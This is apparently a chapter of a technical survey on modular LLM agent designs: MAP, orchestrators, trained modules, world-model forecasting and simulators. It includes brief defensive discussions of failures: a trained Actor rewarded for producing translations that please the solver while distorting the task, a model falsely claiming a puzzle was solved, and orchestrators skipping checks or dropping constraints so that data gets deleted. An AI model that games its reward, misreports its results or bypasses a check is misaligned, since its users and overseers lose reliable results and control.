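A journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. It makes the same claims but puts more emphasis on the similarity between the modules and regions of the human brain. In a Microsoft talk of the same title, Momennejad gives the main result as a rise from 11 to 74 percent on the Tower of Hanoi. The 11 percent is the score of GPT-4 without examples in its prompt, whereas MAP's prompts contain examples. A single GPT-4 instance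 with examples scored 46 percent, and at most 50 percent when it also received the problem-solving strategy from the TaskDecomposer's prompt.

### Which modules mattered

Mondal and colleagues removed one part of MAP at a time and repeated the three-disk test.

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MAP | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without tree search | 32% | 0% |
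| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor hurt performance the most, and only its removal led to illegal moves. The version without tree search and the version without the Monitor both did worse than a single call to GPT-4 with examples. A designer who adds only some of these modules could therefore end up with a worse agent than before, at many times the cost.

This experiment compares checking with not checking. It does not show that the check has to happen in a separate instance, because no version of MAP had one instance propose a move and then check it in the same context. The check also does not require a language model here, since a few lines of code could apply the puzzle's two rules without error. A language model is more useful as a monitor when the rules are hard to write as code, such as "do not delete anything the accounts department may need".

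### What single models have done since

In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 600 Mystery Blocksworld and 200 Logistics problems. One instance, with no modules and no worked examples, solved 52.8 percent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 94 percent of the Logistics problems. The Mystery Blocksworld problems were probably about as hard as those used to test MAP, because GPT-4 without examples solved roughly 0.2 percent in both studies.

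o1-preview was still unreliable on larger problems. With ordinary names but 6 to 20 blocks, it solved only 23.6 percent. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, later tested newer models on much harder tasks, including some with as many as 477 blocks. (The usual PlanBench problems have at most five.) Each model received one prompt and no tools.

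| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised some of the puzzles, including Blocksworld, despite their random names, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But on the four kinds of puzzle it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

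Single models have also overtaken MAP on the Tower of Hanoi. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk problems and failed with nine disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at about seven or eight disks when the model must write the whole solution at once. These tests used the familiar form of the puzzle, which gives the newer models some advantage in the comparison. Still, a seven-disk solution has 127 moves, whereas a four-disk problem never needs more than 15.

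MAP's scores are therefore no longer a reason to prefer six modules to one instance. They show that GPT-4 planned badly without help, and developers have since trained models to do much of what MAP's scaffold did. Planning still takes a lot of computation. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open reasoning model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one Mystery Blocksworld problem.

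Later work gives more support to the case for an independent check. Valmeekam and colleagues combined o1 models with a conventional program that verifies each plan and sends faulty ones back. This improved the results further and guaranteed that any plan the system accepted was correct. None of these studies used a recent reasoning model in MAP's six modules, so it is unclear whether the rest of the design would still help.

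### Control by a fixed program

MAP's modules supply judgements, but the scaffold's code sets the order in which they run. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveys 22 systems and distinguishes designs in which the developer fixes the number of model calls per task from designs in which a model determines it. MAP falls between the two. No module can change the order or skip the Monitor, but the Monitor's rejections and the Orchestrator's answers affect how many times each loop runs.

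*ORCH* describes an agent that answers multiple-choice exams and leaves slightly more decisions to the model. One instance splits each question into three sub-questions. If these look unreliable, the program replaces them with three that the developers wrote in advance.

A fixed program can carry out very long tasks if the designer knows how to divide them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handles one move. The scaffold discards answers that show signs of trouble and repeatedly queries the model for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of any other.

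A simple model shows why voting works so well here. Suppose that each call is right with probability p, that only one wrong answer is possible, and that errors are independent. The wrong answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If a single call picks the right move 99 percent of the time, an agent that relies on single calls has almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If a move must instead lead by four votes to be chosen, the agent picks a wrong move only about once in 96 million moves and has about a 99 percent chance of completing the million without an error. However, few real tasks divide into a million steps that a designer can specify in advance.

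### Control by a prompted orchestrator

When the steps depend on what the agent finds, a developer can hand control to another instance. Its system prompt lists the available modules or tools, and it writes which one to call and what input to give it. Weber calls this the orchestrator-worker design if the central instance divides the task among others. In a related design, the reason-and-act loop, one instance reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it judges the task complete. The tools can include other instances. Weber finds this loop in the coding agents of four major providers.

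On the server, a prompted orchestrator could look at the disk first. If it found that 60 gigabytes were in a folder of abandoned downloads, it could skip the other remedies and ask only for a forecast of what deleting that folder would do. The fixed program would make all six calls regardless. But a prompted orchestrator could also skip the forecast, because only its instructions tell it to ask for one. If a check must always happen, it belongs in the scaffold, which can block any command that no filter has approved.

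This design relies on the model using the right skill at the right moment, an ability that Mondal and colleagues found lacking in GPT-4. Models have become much better at planning since then, which may explain why developers now trust them with control. However, planning tests such as Blocksworld give a model a complete list of legal actions and their effects, while an orchestrator has to work out for itself what its helpers are good at. Good scores on these tests are therefore only indirect evidence that a model can do this.

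### Control by a trained orchestrator

A developer can also train a model specifically to direct others, usually by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model tries many ways of handling a task, a program scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator with 7 billion weights to direct larger models from several companies. The Conductor writes each worker's instructions and determines which workers see each other's output. The researchers varied the pool of workers during training so that the Conductor would learn to manage models it had not worked with before. They report that the whole system outperformed each of its workers on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and GPQA,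 a set of difficult science questions.

A small model can therefore direct larger ones usefully. The result is weaker evidence about agents built from copies of one model, because the Conductor can send each question to the worker best at it. Comparing the system with each worker alone also does not separate the benefit of good direction from the benefit of consulting several different models.

The main difficulty in training an orchestrator is working out which decision caused the result. If an agent makes thirty calls and fails, the cause could be a bad division of the task, a vague instruction or a worker's own mistake. *E³-Orch* (2026) handles this by returning to the same point in a task, trying different decisions from there and comparing the results. It trains only the orchestrator, which earns reward for success and for complete, workable plans, and loses reward for cost.

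*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, finds very few methods that measure how much a single message contributed to the outcome. It names Kimi as the public example of a trained orchestrator. It also notes that academic experiments mostly use fixed or moderate-sized teams, while some companies' systems may involve hundreds of helpers.

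The modules can also be trained while the program around them stays fixed. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 7 billion weights for three roles. The Actor translates a planning problem from English into a formal language, and a conventional planning program, the solver, looks for a plan. The Judge estimates whether the solver will succeed. If the solver fails, the Editor uses the error messages to repair the translation, up to a fixed number of attempts.

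The system solved 71 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems and 58 percent of Logistics problems, each give or take about five points. An untrained version, in which GPT-4o writes the translation for the solver, solved 37 and 18 percent. The trained system beat o1-preview's published score on Mystery Blocksworld but fell well below it on Logistics. Because the solver does the planning, these results mainly show the value of training a model to translate well and repair its errors.

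Each role has its own reward. If rewards depended only on the final result, a skilled Editor could make up for the Actor's poor first drafts, and training would do little to improve the Actor. The Editor's reward is 1 for a successful repair and 0 for a failure, minus a small amount for each attempt, so training favors repairs that take few attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for the three roles to share weights, as they do for about 95 percent of the model. An Actor with its own network could learn to produce translations that satisfy the solver but distort the problem, without affecting the Judge or the Editor. Under simplifying assumptions about small changes to the weights, the possible gain from such translations grows with the square root of the number of weights that only the Actor uses, and sharing keeps that number small. This argument concerns training, and the roles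 can still have the same blind spots because they share weights.

### Stopping too early or too late

An agent should stop when it has reached its goal, when the goal is impossible, or when further effort is not worthwhile. Language models make mistakes about all three. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. It made an illegal move at step 23, made more after that, and at step 63 generated the claim that all the disks were on the last peg. A program could have rejected that claim by counting moves, since the puzzle takes at least 127.

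Models can also give up by putting in less effort. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models used far fewer tokens once a puzzle exceeded their abilities. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and stopping early may be the right response to those.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite failure. A reasoning model with 32 billion weights had to move 18 disks under the usual Tower of Hanoi rules, with the extra condition that the number of moves of each disk follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The model made no progress and repeated the same thought almost word for word. The task is impossible because moving 18 disks takes at least 262,143 moves, and the first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to only 6,764. The model had already written down the formula for the minimum, so it could have compared the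 two numbers and stopped.

o1-preview, too, struggled to recognise impossible tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals. It correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, useless plan for the other 54. Given solvable problems with random names, it called 11.5 percent of them impossible.

MAP's Orchestrator only checks whether a state matches the goal, so it cannot signal that a goal is impossible. The scaffold therefore limits the number of moves. On three-disk problems the limit is ten, which is three more than needed if all the disks start on the first peg. On the PlanBench problems, the limit is the length of a known solution plus four. That works in an experiment, but not for an agent with a new task, which has no known solution.

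Another limit in MAP would be dangerous in an agent with real permissions. After ten checks by the Monitor without an acceptable move, the scaffold uses the Actor's latest proposal anyway. In a puzzle, the worst result is one failed problem. On the server, the same rule could run a command that the filter had rejected every time. The scaffold should stop there and leave the decision to a person.

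Keeping a list of visited positions would prevent some endless loops. In one run, MAP failed six three-disk problems and returned to an earlier position in five of them. The published procedure does not compare new positions with old ones, though such a list would take only a few lines of code. An agent that works outside a puzzle would need a looser rule, since repeating a check can be sensible if something has changed in between.

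### Losing the goal

A module usually works toward the goal another module has given it, which can differ from what the user wanted. In MAP, the Actor receives the subgoal instead of the final goal until the agent has reached the subgoal. If the TaskDecomposer chooses a bad subgoal, the Monitor will not detect the mistake, because it only checks whether moves are legal, and the Orchestrator will confirm success when the agent reaches that subgoal. Bad subgoals contributed to two of the six failures. The damage was limited because MAP returns to the original goal afterwards.

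In the system that Zhang and colleagues trained, the solver sees only the Actor's translation of the problem. If the Actor leaves out a condition, the solver cannot recover it and may find a perfect plan for an easier problem. Training could encourage such omissions, because the Actor is rewarded when the solver succeeds. After training, the system found a plan that counted as a success for 70.8 percent of problems across four kinds of task. The figure was 66.3 percent when Zhang and colleagues also required the translation to be faithful to the original problem.

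A prompted orchestrator runs the same risk each time it writes instructions for a helper. If the server agent's orchestrator shortens the user's request to "free 40 gigabytes" and omits that the site must stay up, a helper might delete the database's working files and correctly report that it has freed 40 gigabytes. The orchestrator could also treat the task as done if its context holds only that report and a summary of the task. A sensible precaution is to have the scaffold copy the user's request word for word into the context of whichever module declares the task complete.

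### Choosing by a poor estimate

Most of MAP's failures came from choosing badly among legal moves. In all six problems it failed, the Actor at least once proposed no move that made progress, and the Evaluator at least once preferred a worse move to a better one. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes in that run.

One likely cause is a rule in the Evaluator's prompt for estimating the distance to the goal. Mondal and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate the rule, then instructed the Evaluator to use it. The rule scores each disk separately, taking the difference between its current and correct heights in the stack and adding a penalty if it is on the wrong peg. The estimate is the sum of these scores. GPT-4's output included the claim that this rule never overestimates the distance.

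The problem appears at the opening move, where positions one and three moves from the subgoal get the same estimate. The subgoal is to have the medium disk at the bottom of peg B with the small disk on top of it. Each disk on the wrong peg adds a penalty of q. In the position one move away, the medium disk is in place and the small disk is on peg C, one level too low and on the wrong peg, so the estimate is 1 + q. In the position three moves away, the small disk is at the bottom of B and the medium disk is at the bottom of C. The small disk is on the right peg but one level too low, which adds 1, and the medium disk is at the right height but on the wrong peg, which adds q, so the estimate is also 1 + q.

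So the rule gives both positions the same score, whatever the penalty. MAP breaks ties at random, so if the Evaluator applied the rule exactly, the first move of the puzzle would be random. GPT-4's claim is also false, since 1 + q is more than one for any positive penalty. Deeper search does not reliably fix a rule like this, because the scaffold still compares positions by the same faulty scores.

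Agents often produce a good plan but fail to choose it. Mondal and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts ten times on a navigation task in which a door had closed. They found at least one correct plan for every problem, but on average only 33 percent of the plans were correct. The experimenters could identify the correct plans because they knew the answers.

Training can improve the estimates if reliable data is available. Zhang and colleagues compared their Judge's predictions with what the solver actually did, and penalised it most for being confident about translations that failed. A developer could train the server agent's chooser in a similar way on records of past repairs and their effects. Those records would not include the effects of rejected remedies, so the chooser would still depend on forecasts for them.

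## The imagination module

The proposer and the forecaster on the server are both imagination modules, but they fail in different ways. If the proposer leaves out the best remedy, no later module can choose it. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that a remedy is harmless, the chooser may pick it over a better one. The Modular Agentic Planner also separates these jobs. Its Actor proposes moves, and its Predictor and Evaluator work out what those moves would lead to.

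### Producing different candidates

Suppose a single proposal has a 20 percent chance of being a good remedy. Five independent proposals would include at least one good remedy 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), while five copies of the same proposal would do so only 20 percent of the time. With repeated calls to one model, the chance is usually in between, because the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities on every call. If most of the advice in the model's training data starts with deleting old logs, most of its proposals will too. Further training on answers that people rated highly can narrow the range of proposals even more, since raters tend to approve of familiar answers.

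The simplest way to avoid repeated proposals is to ask for several in one call. The model then has its first proposal in context when it writes the second, which it would not have if each came from a separate call. However, the first proposal can also influence the rest. For example, after "delete the old logs", the model may propose "delete the old caches".

A developer can also raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

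pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 the answer begins with "delete" 80 percent of the time, "compress" 15 percent and "move" 5 percent. At T = 2 these become 59, 26 and 15 percent, and the chance that three separate calls all begin with "delete" falls from 51 to 21 percent. But the temperature applies to every token, including those where only one choice is right. If a command has 20 tokens, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct at T = 1 and one possible wrong alternative, the whole command is correct 98 percent of the time at T = 1 but only 54 percent at T = 2. It is therefore safer to generate the ideas at a high temperature and the commands at a low one.

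At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer to the same prompt. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending the same prompts several times. GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer every time for only 3 of 17 prompts, while two small open models did so for all 17. A developer who needs to reproduce a set of proposals should therefore save them.

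Different instructions can make the output more varied without making each token less reliable, but how much variety they add depends on the instruction. In Ji's fact-checking panel, only the skeptic's errors differed much from those of the other roles. In the disk example, telling one instance to "free space without deleting anything" and another to "find out what is filling the disk and stop it" would probably produce more variety than giving them two job titles.

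Another method is to seed each call with an unrelated concept. The scaffold picks a random word, such as "library", and prompts the model for a remedy that the word suggests. The model might propose storing old files elsewhere, keeping a catalogue of them on the server, and fetching them on request. The randomness comes from the scaffold, so the temperature can stay low. Many seeds will produce nothing useful, so the developer should count how many distinct, workable remedies come from a hundred seeded calls and compare that with a hundred ordinary ones.

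Considering more candidate actions takes more computation when each one needs its own forecast. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for websites and desktop software that limits the number of forecasts in two ways. Its proposer offers several actions only when it is uncertain about the next move, and otherwise offers one. The same model then removes duplicate proposals, so that "click Save" and "press the Save button" do not each get a forecast.

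### Predicting, scoring and choosing

Let s be the current state, such as a description of the server, and let g be the goal. The proposer writes m candidate actions, a₁ to aₘ. The agent then carries out three steps:

1. Predict the state that would follow each action: ŝⱼ = M(s, aⱼ)
2. Score each predicted state: vⱼ = V(ŝⱼ, g)
3. Choose the action aⱼ with the highest vⱼ

M is the world model, and V is a *value function*, which estimates how promising a state is for reaching the goal. The scaffold executes the chosen action, reads the real state that results and starts again. With four candidates and a separate call for each prediction and each score, one round takes nine calls, including one for the proposals.

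The second step is more complicated if an action can have several outcomes. Suppose deleting the logs is harmless 95 percent of the time, with a value of 10, but destroys needed records 5 percent of the time, with a value of −500. The average value of deletion is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5, so moving the backups, with a certain value of 6, is the better choice. A forecaster that describes only the most likely outcome would make deletion look better than moving the backups, so a developer should ask for the unlikely outcomes too, or sample several forecasts per action.

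M can be as simple as a language-model prompt containing the state, the action and a question about what would happen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that produce text, describes several web agents that work this way. WebDreamer prompts GPT-4o to predict the page that would follow each click, then picks the click with the best predicted result. WMA uses a model trained to describe only what would change, because a web page can fill thousands of tokens while a click usually alters a few elements. SimuRA summarises the page in ordinary language and simulates broader actions over one or more steps before executing anything. According to the survey, SimuRA consistently completed more web-browsing tasks than planning without simulation did.

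R-WoM follows the same loop but makes fewer model calls when looking several steps ahead. Earlier agents called the model again for each step of each candidate's future, so looking three steps ahead for three candidates took at least nine calls. R-WoM's world model writes all the steps of one candidate's future in a single chain of reasoning, which reduces the number of calls to three. R-WoM then ranks the futures against each other instead of scoring each one separately, because Mei and colleagues found that separate scores often failed to distinguish plausible futures that differed only slightly.

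Language models seem fairly good at this kind of comparison. Mei and colleagues tested three models on pairs of short screen sequences, one from a successful attempt at a task and one from a failed attempt. The models picked the more promising sequence 84 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

One model can serve as both M and V. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a small language model plays grid games by writing a prediction for each available move and an assessment of the current position, such as how likely it is to lead to a win. The model then picks the move with the most favorable predicted result. Because its value function returns text, a person can read why a move looked good, but a scaffold cannot sort descriptions as easily as numbers.

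### Errors over several steps

If each prediction is right with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of n predictions is entirely right with probability pⁿ. A predictor that is right 95 percent of the time at each step gets all ten steps right about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. By the fourteenth step, the probability is below half. To get all ten steps right 90 percent of the time, the predictor must be about 99 percent accurate per step.

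Ni and colleagues' experiments with the board game Diplomacy provide a check on this formula. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Each writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on past games. Given the current board and every player's orders, the trained model predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would be right after five steps 11.7 percent of the time. In 500 tests in which the model had to build on its own predictions, it got the fifth board exactly right 13.2 percent of the time.

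The formula overestimated the accuracy of GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training on the game. The model predicted single boards correctly 40.5 percent of the time, so the formula gives about 1.1 percent over five steps, but it got the fifth board right in only 0.2 percent of the tests. Its errors were probably not independent. Once the model puts an army in the wrong place, it has to predict the next board from orders that don't fit the one it just predicted.

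An exact match is a strict standard, however. On a measure that scores units one by one, the trained model still got 94.1 percent on the fifth board. An agent needs only the details that affect its choice, but a forecast can miss those details and get almost everything else right. Li and colleagues give the example of a predicted shopping page that closely resembles the real one but omits the product the agent was looking for. Some researchers therefore train world models to preserve the agent's next decision rather than reproduce the wording of the page.

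An agent can also limit the damage by executing one action and checking the real result before it predicts again, so that errors build up only over the steps it looks ahead. This helps little when the first action cannot be undone and its main consequences come later, as with the records that the accounts department needs in December.

### Giving the forecaster better information

A model that predicts single steps well may still know little about a particular program. When Mei and colleagues gave three models a screen and an action, the models chose the correct next screen from two options 77 to 86 percent of the time. But only 50 to 65 percent of their plans for whole tasks matched the documented procedure. In one example, an agent had to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. It had a plausible plan but lost the cursor's position and got stuck.

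R-WoM addresses this by looking up tutorials. The scaffold turns the task into a search query, retrieves passages and has a model rank them by relevance. The world model reads the top-ranked passages before predicting. With the right tutorial, the agent in the screenshot example used the program's "Insert Image" command and kept the cursor in place.

Retrieved tutorials raised the share of correct plans to between 85 and 95 percent, but the correct procedures came from tutorials of the same kind, so a model could do well by copying. Task completion is better evidence. R-WoM completed up to 23.4 percent more tasks than other agents on part of OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and up to 16.3 percent more on part of WebArena, a test of web tasks. These are relative gains, so an agent that had completed 20 percent of the tasks would complete about 25 percent with the larger gain. Li and colleagues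 also report that the simulated futures on OSWorld were useful for up to three steps and less useful beyond that.

If nobody has written a tutorial, the agent can write its own notes. Wang and colleagues' agent starts without a game's rules. It periodically reviews a record of play and revises a written list of rules, which its world model uses to make predictions. After training, it won 54 percent of Minesweeper games, while a model that received the correct rules but no training won 26 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the notes, because training also changed the winning agent's weights. A version that trained without writing rules improved very little, which is better evidence that the notes helped.

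Training the forecaster on more examples can help more than choosing a larger model. In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy tests, a model with 1.7 billion weights predicted 59.7 percent of boards correctly after training on 20,000 examples and 88.4 percent after training on 320,000. A model almost five times larger, trained on 20,000 examples, reached only 65.1 percent. The models had every player's orders in these tests.

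A program can replace the language model's forecast when the rules are precise. Li and colleagues describe a system in which a language model translates a game's rules into Python and a search program uses that code to look ahead. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested. On the server, an ordinary command can measure how much space a folder takes up, so the language model only has to forecast who might miss the files.

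### Agents that misuse an accurate simulator

Better predictions do not help if the agent ignores or misunderstands them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents a simulator that was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Nine models that work with both images and text did four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding a location in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

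In the first condition, the prompt did not mention the simulator. In the second, the agent could at every step either try an action in the simulator or execute it for real. In the third, it had to simulate before acting. The table gives the results for the first two conditions, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
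|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, by 4 to 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and their average gains were tiny. GPT-5 gained more in some games, going from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 percent in Sokoban. Requiring simulation lowered average performance on every task.

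Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the reasons the simulator had helped or harmed. Agents often kept making new plans without carrying any of them out, or misread what the simulator had returned. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates. This may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard.

In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count toward the same limit, so an agent that simulates five moves has five fewer real ones. Some of the drop in success may come from agents running out of steps rather than from a problem with foresight.

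The researchers also gave the models visual questions, such as how a scene would look from another position, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and seven of the nine models used it for fewer than 10 percent of the questions. Average accuracy hardly changed. When models did call the generator, they often used it to confirm their first guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a convincing picture of the wrong answer.

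Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several hypotheses and comparing the results. They also propose separate modules for deciding whether to simulate or act, for checking the outcomes, and for storing the goal and past observations. They did not test such an agent. In their experiments, a single instance had to decide when to simulate, interpret the results and remember the task, all in one growing context. In R-WoM, the scaffold simulates the candidates and includes every forecast in the comparison. The January results are therefore a reason to put the loop into code instead of offering the simulator as an optional tool, but they do not show how well that would work.

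### When other people act too

A forecast is harder when the result also depends on what other people do. For example, while the server agent is planning, a colleague may start a backup that fills the remaining space. Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, published in October 2026, separate this problem from learning the rules. Their models predicted the next board given either every player's orders or only the agent's own. The table gives the results for the trained Qwen3-8B.

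| Measure | Every player's orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Next board exactly right | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Next board exactly right, when units move and fight | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Plan succeeds inside the model | 55.6% | 82.8% |
| Same plan succeeds in the real game | 50.6% | 42.2% |

More training examples helped little when the other players' orders were missing. The smaller model predicted 20.1 percent of boards correctly with 20,000 examples and 25.4 percent with 320,000. Asking Qwen3-8B to first predict the other players' behavior raised its score only from 20.8 to 22.9 percent.

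To measure how often plans succeeded, the researchers had DipNet, an existing program trained to imitate human players, choose the agent's orders for ten rounds. A plan succeeded if the agent ended with at least as many supply centers, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. DipNet first chose orders in a simulated game, where the language model predicted each new board, and the researchers then replayed those orders in the real game. When the model was given only the agent's orders, the predicted success rate was nearly twice the actual rate. GPT-6-Sol overestimated success just as much, with 83.6 percent in the simulation and 39.8 percent in the real game. The simulated opponents were presumably easier to beat than the real ones.

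When DipNet played directly in the real game, it succeeded 65.0 percent of the time. Comparing this with planning in the model is unfair, because direct play let DipNet respond to each new board, while the replayed plan continued with its old orders even after the board had changed and some of them were no longer legal. An agent that predicted again after every real move would probably lose less performance.

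In a second experiment, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders before each round in which units moved, and a language model predicted the board that would follow each set. The agent played the set with the best predicted result. When the model was given the opponents' orders, choosing among more sets led to more supply centers, and the best-trained model did almost as well as the game's rules engine. When the model was given only the agent's orders, choosing among more sets brought almost no gain.

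As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not. Random forecasting errors are enough to produce this effect. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, but each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The agent picks the candidate with the highest forecast, which is on average 0.56σ too high with two candidates, 1.54σ with ten and 2.07σ with 32. Generating more varied ideas therefore helps only if the forecasts are accurate enough to tell them apart. The agent should also expect its chosen plan to do worse than predicted.

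Forecasts for two actions can differ only because the forecaster imagined different moves by the opponents. The researchers tested this by replacing the agent's orders with others that left the next board unchanged. The trained Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a difference 59.6 percent of the time when it had to imagine the other players' orders, and 29.4 percent of the time when it knew them. A scaffold could reduce the errors that come from imagining by having one module guess the other players' orders and giving the forecaster the same guess for every candidate action. Repeating the comparison with several guesses would also show whether an action is good only under one of them.

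These models were more useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a new player on 1,000 successful real games, and it succeeded in 47.5 percent of test games. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised its success rate to 53.5 percent, almost as much as adding 1,000 more real ones (54.0 percent). A player trained on 2,000 imagined games alone reached only 47.5 percent. Each player played 200 test games, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

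### Deciding when to simulate

If simulation changes the agent's choice with probability q and improves the result by an average of d when it does, the agent should simulate when q × d is greater than c, the value of the resources it uses, including tokens and time. If the forecasts are misleading, d can be negative, and simulation then does harm even if c is zero.

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in May, a model learns to make this decision. Three of the developers had also worked on SimuRA. The new agent, SR²AM, divides each turn into three parts. A "configurator" decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without a plan. If a plan is needed, a planner writes a sequence of actions and the states it expects to follow. An actor then chooses the next action. If u is the configurator's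 decision, c the plan and a the action, the probability of taking an action in state s is:

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, c) × p(c | s, u) × p(u | s)

The sum is over all possible decisions and plans. At run time all three parts are stages in one model's chain of reasoning, so SR²AM is a single-instance agent. But separate modules produced the training data for its first version. The configurator was a copy of OpenAI's o4-mini that could call other copies prompted to plan, summarise progress or reflect. Deng and colleagues kept the records that led to correct answers and trained a model with 8 billion weights to reproduce the whole process by itself.

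The second version, with 30 billion weights, learned from the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, after another model had added explicit plans and predicted states. It averaged 71.3 percent correct answers on eleven tests of mathematics, science, data tables and web research. MiroThinker, an agent of similar size, scored 74.2 percent but used about twice as many reasoning tokens (11,295 compared with 5,518).

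To see where the gain came from, Deng and colleagues removed parts of the training data and repeated the first stage of training.

| Training data | Reasoning tokens per task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Plans without the structure of actions and predicted states | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| A plan on every turn | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning only | 3,844 | 65.3% |

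Predicting states explicitly and choosing when to plan each added 1.4 points. With 330 questions and three attempts at each, differences this small could be chance. The token savings from choosing when to plan are clearer, since a model that planned on every turn used 11 percent more. But DeepSeek's unedited reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy with even fewer tokens, so at this stage the added plans used more tokens than they saved.

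The structure appeared to matter more during reinforcement learning. After 400 training steps, the 8-billion-weight version of SR²AM answered 56.2 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for the same base model reasoning freely, and used 34 percent fewer tokens. SR²AM had also learned from 4,845 worked examples before this training, which may explain part of its lead. In a separate test with examples from the same teacher, structured examples led to scores only 1.2 to 3.5 points higher than unstructured ones.

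Training changed how far ahead SR²AM planned more than how often. In the larger version, the average plan became 22.8 percent longer, while the share of turns with a plan rose from about 84 to 86 percent. For web research, the training plans never went beyond two steps, because the result of a search is hard to predict. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often the predicted states came true, so it is unclear whether SR²AM's success depended on accurate forecasts.

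A developer can handle some cases with a simple rule. If the real result is easy to obtain and undo, the agent should try the action instead of imagining it. The server agent can list a folder's contents, or copy the backups and check the copies before deleting the originals. It should forecast the results only of actions it can't undo, such as deleting the logs.

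## The filter: selecting outputs in place of a person

People who ask a language model for something difficult, such as a name for a company, rarely take its first answer. They ask several times, skim ten answers and keep one, often after telling the model what was wrong with an earlier attempt. An agent has no person to choose among its outputs, so this selection happens only if the designer adds a filter.

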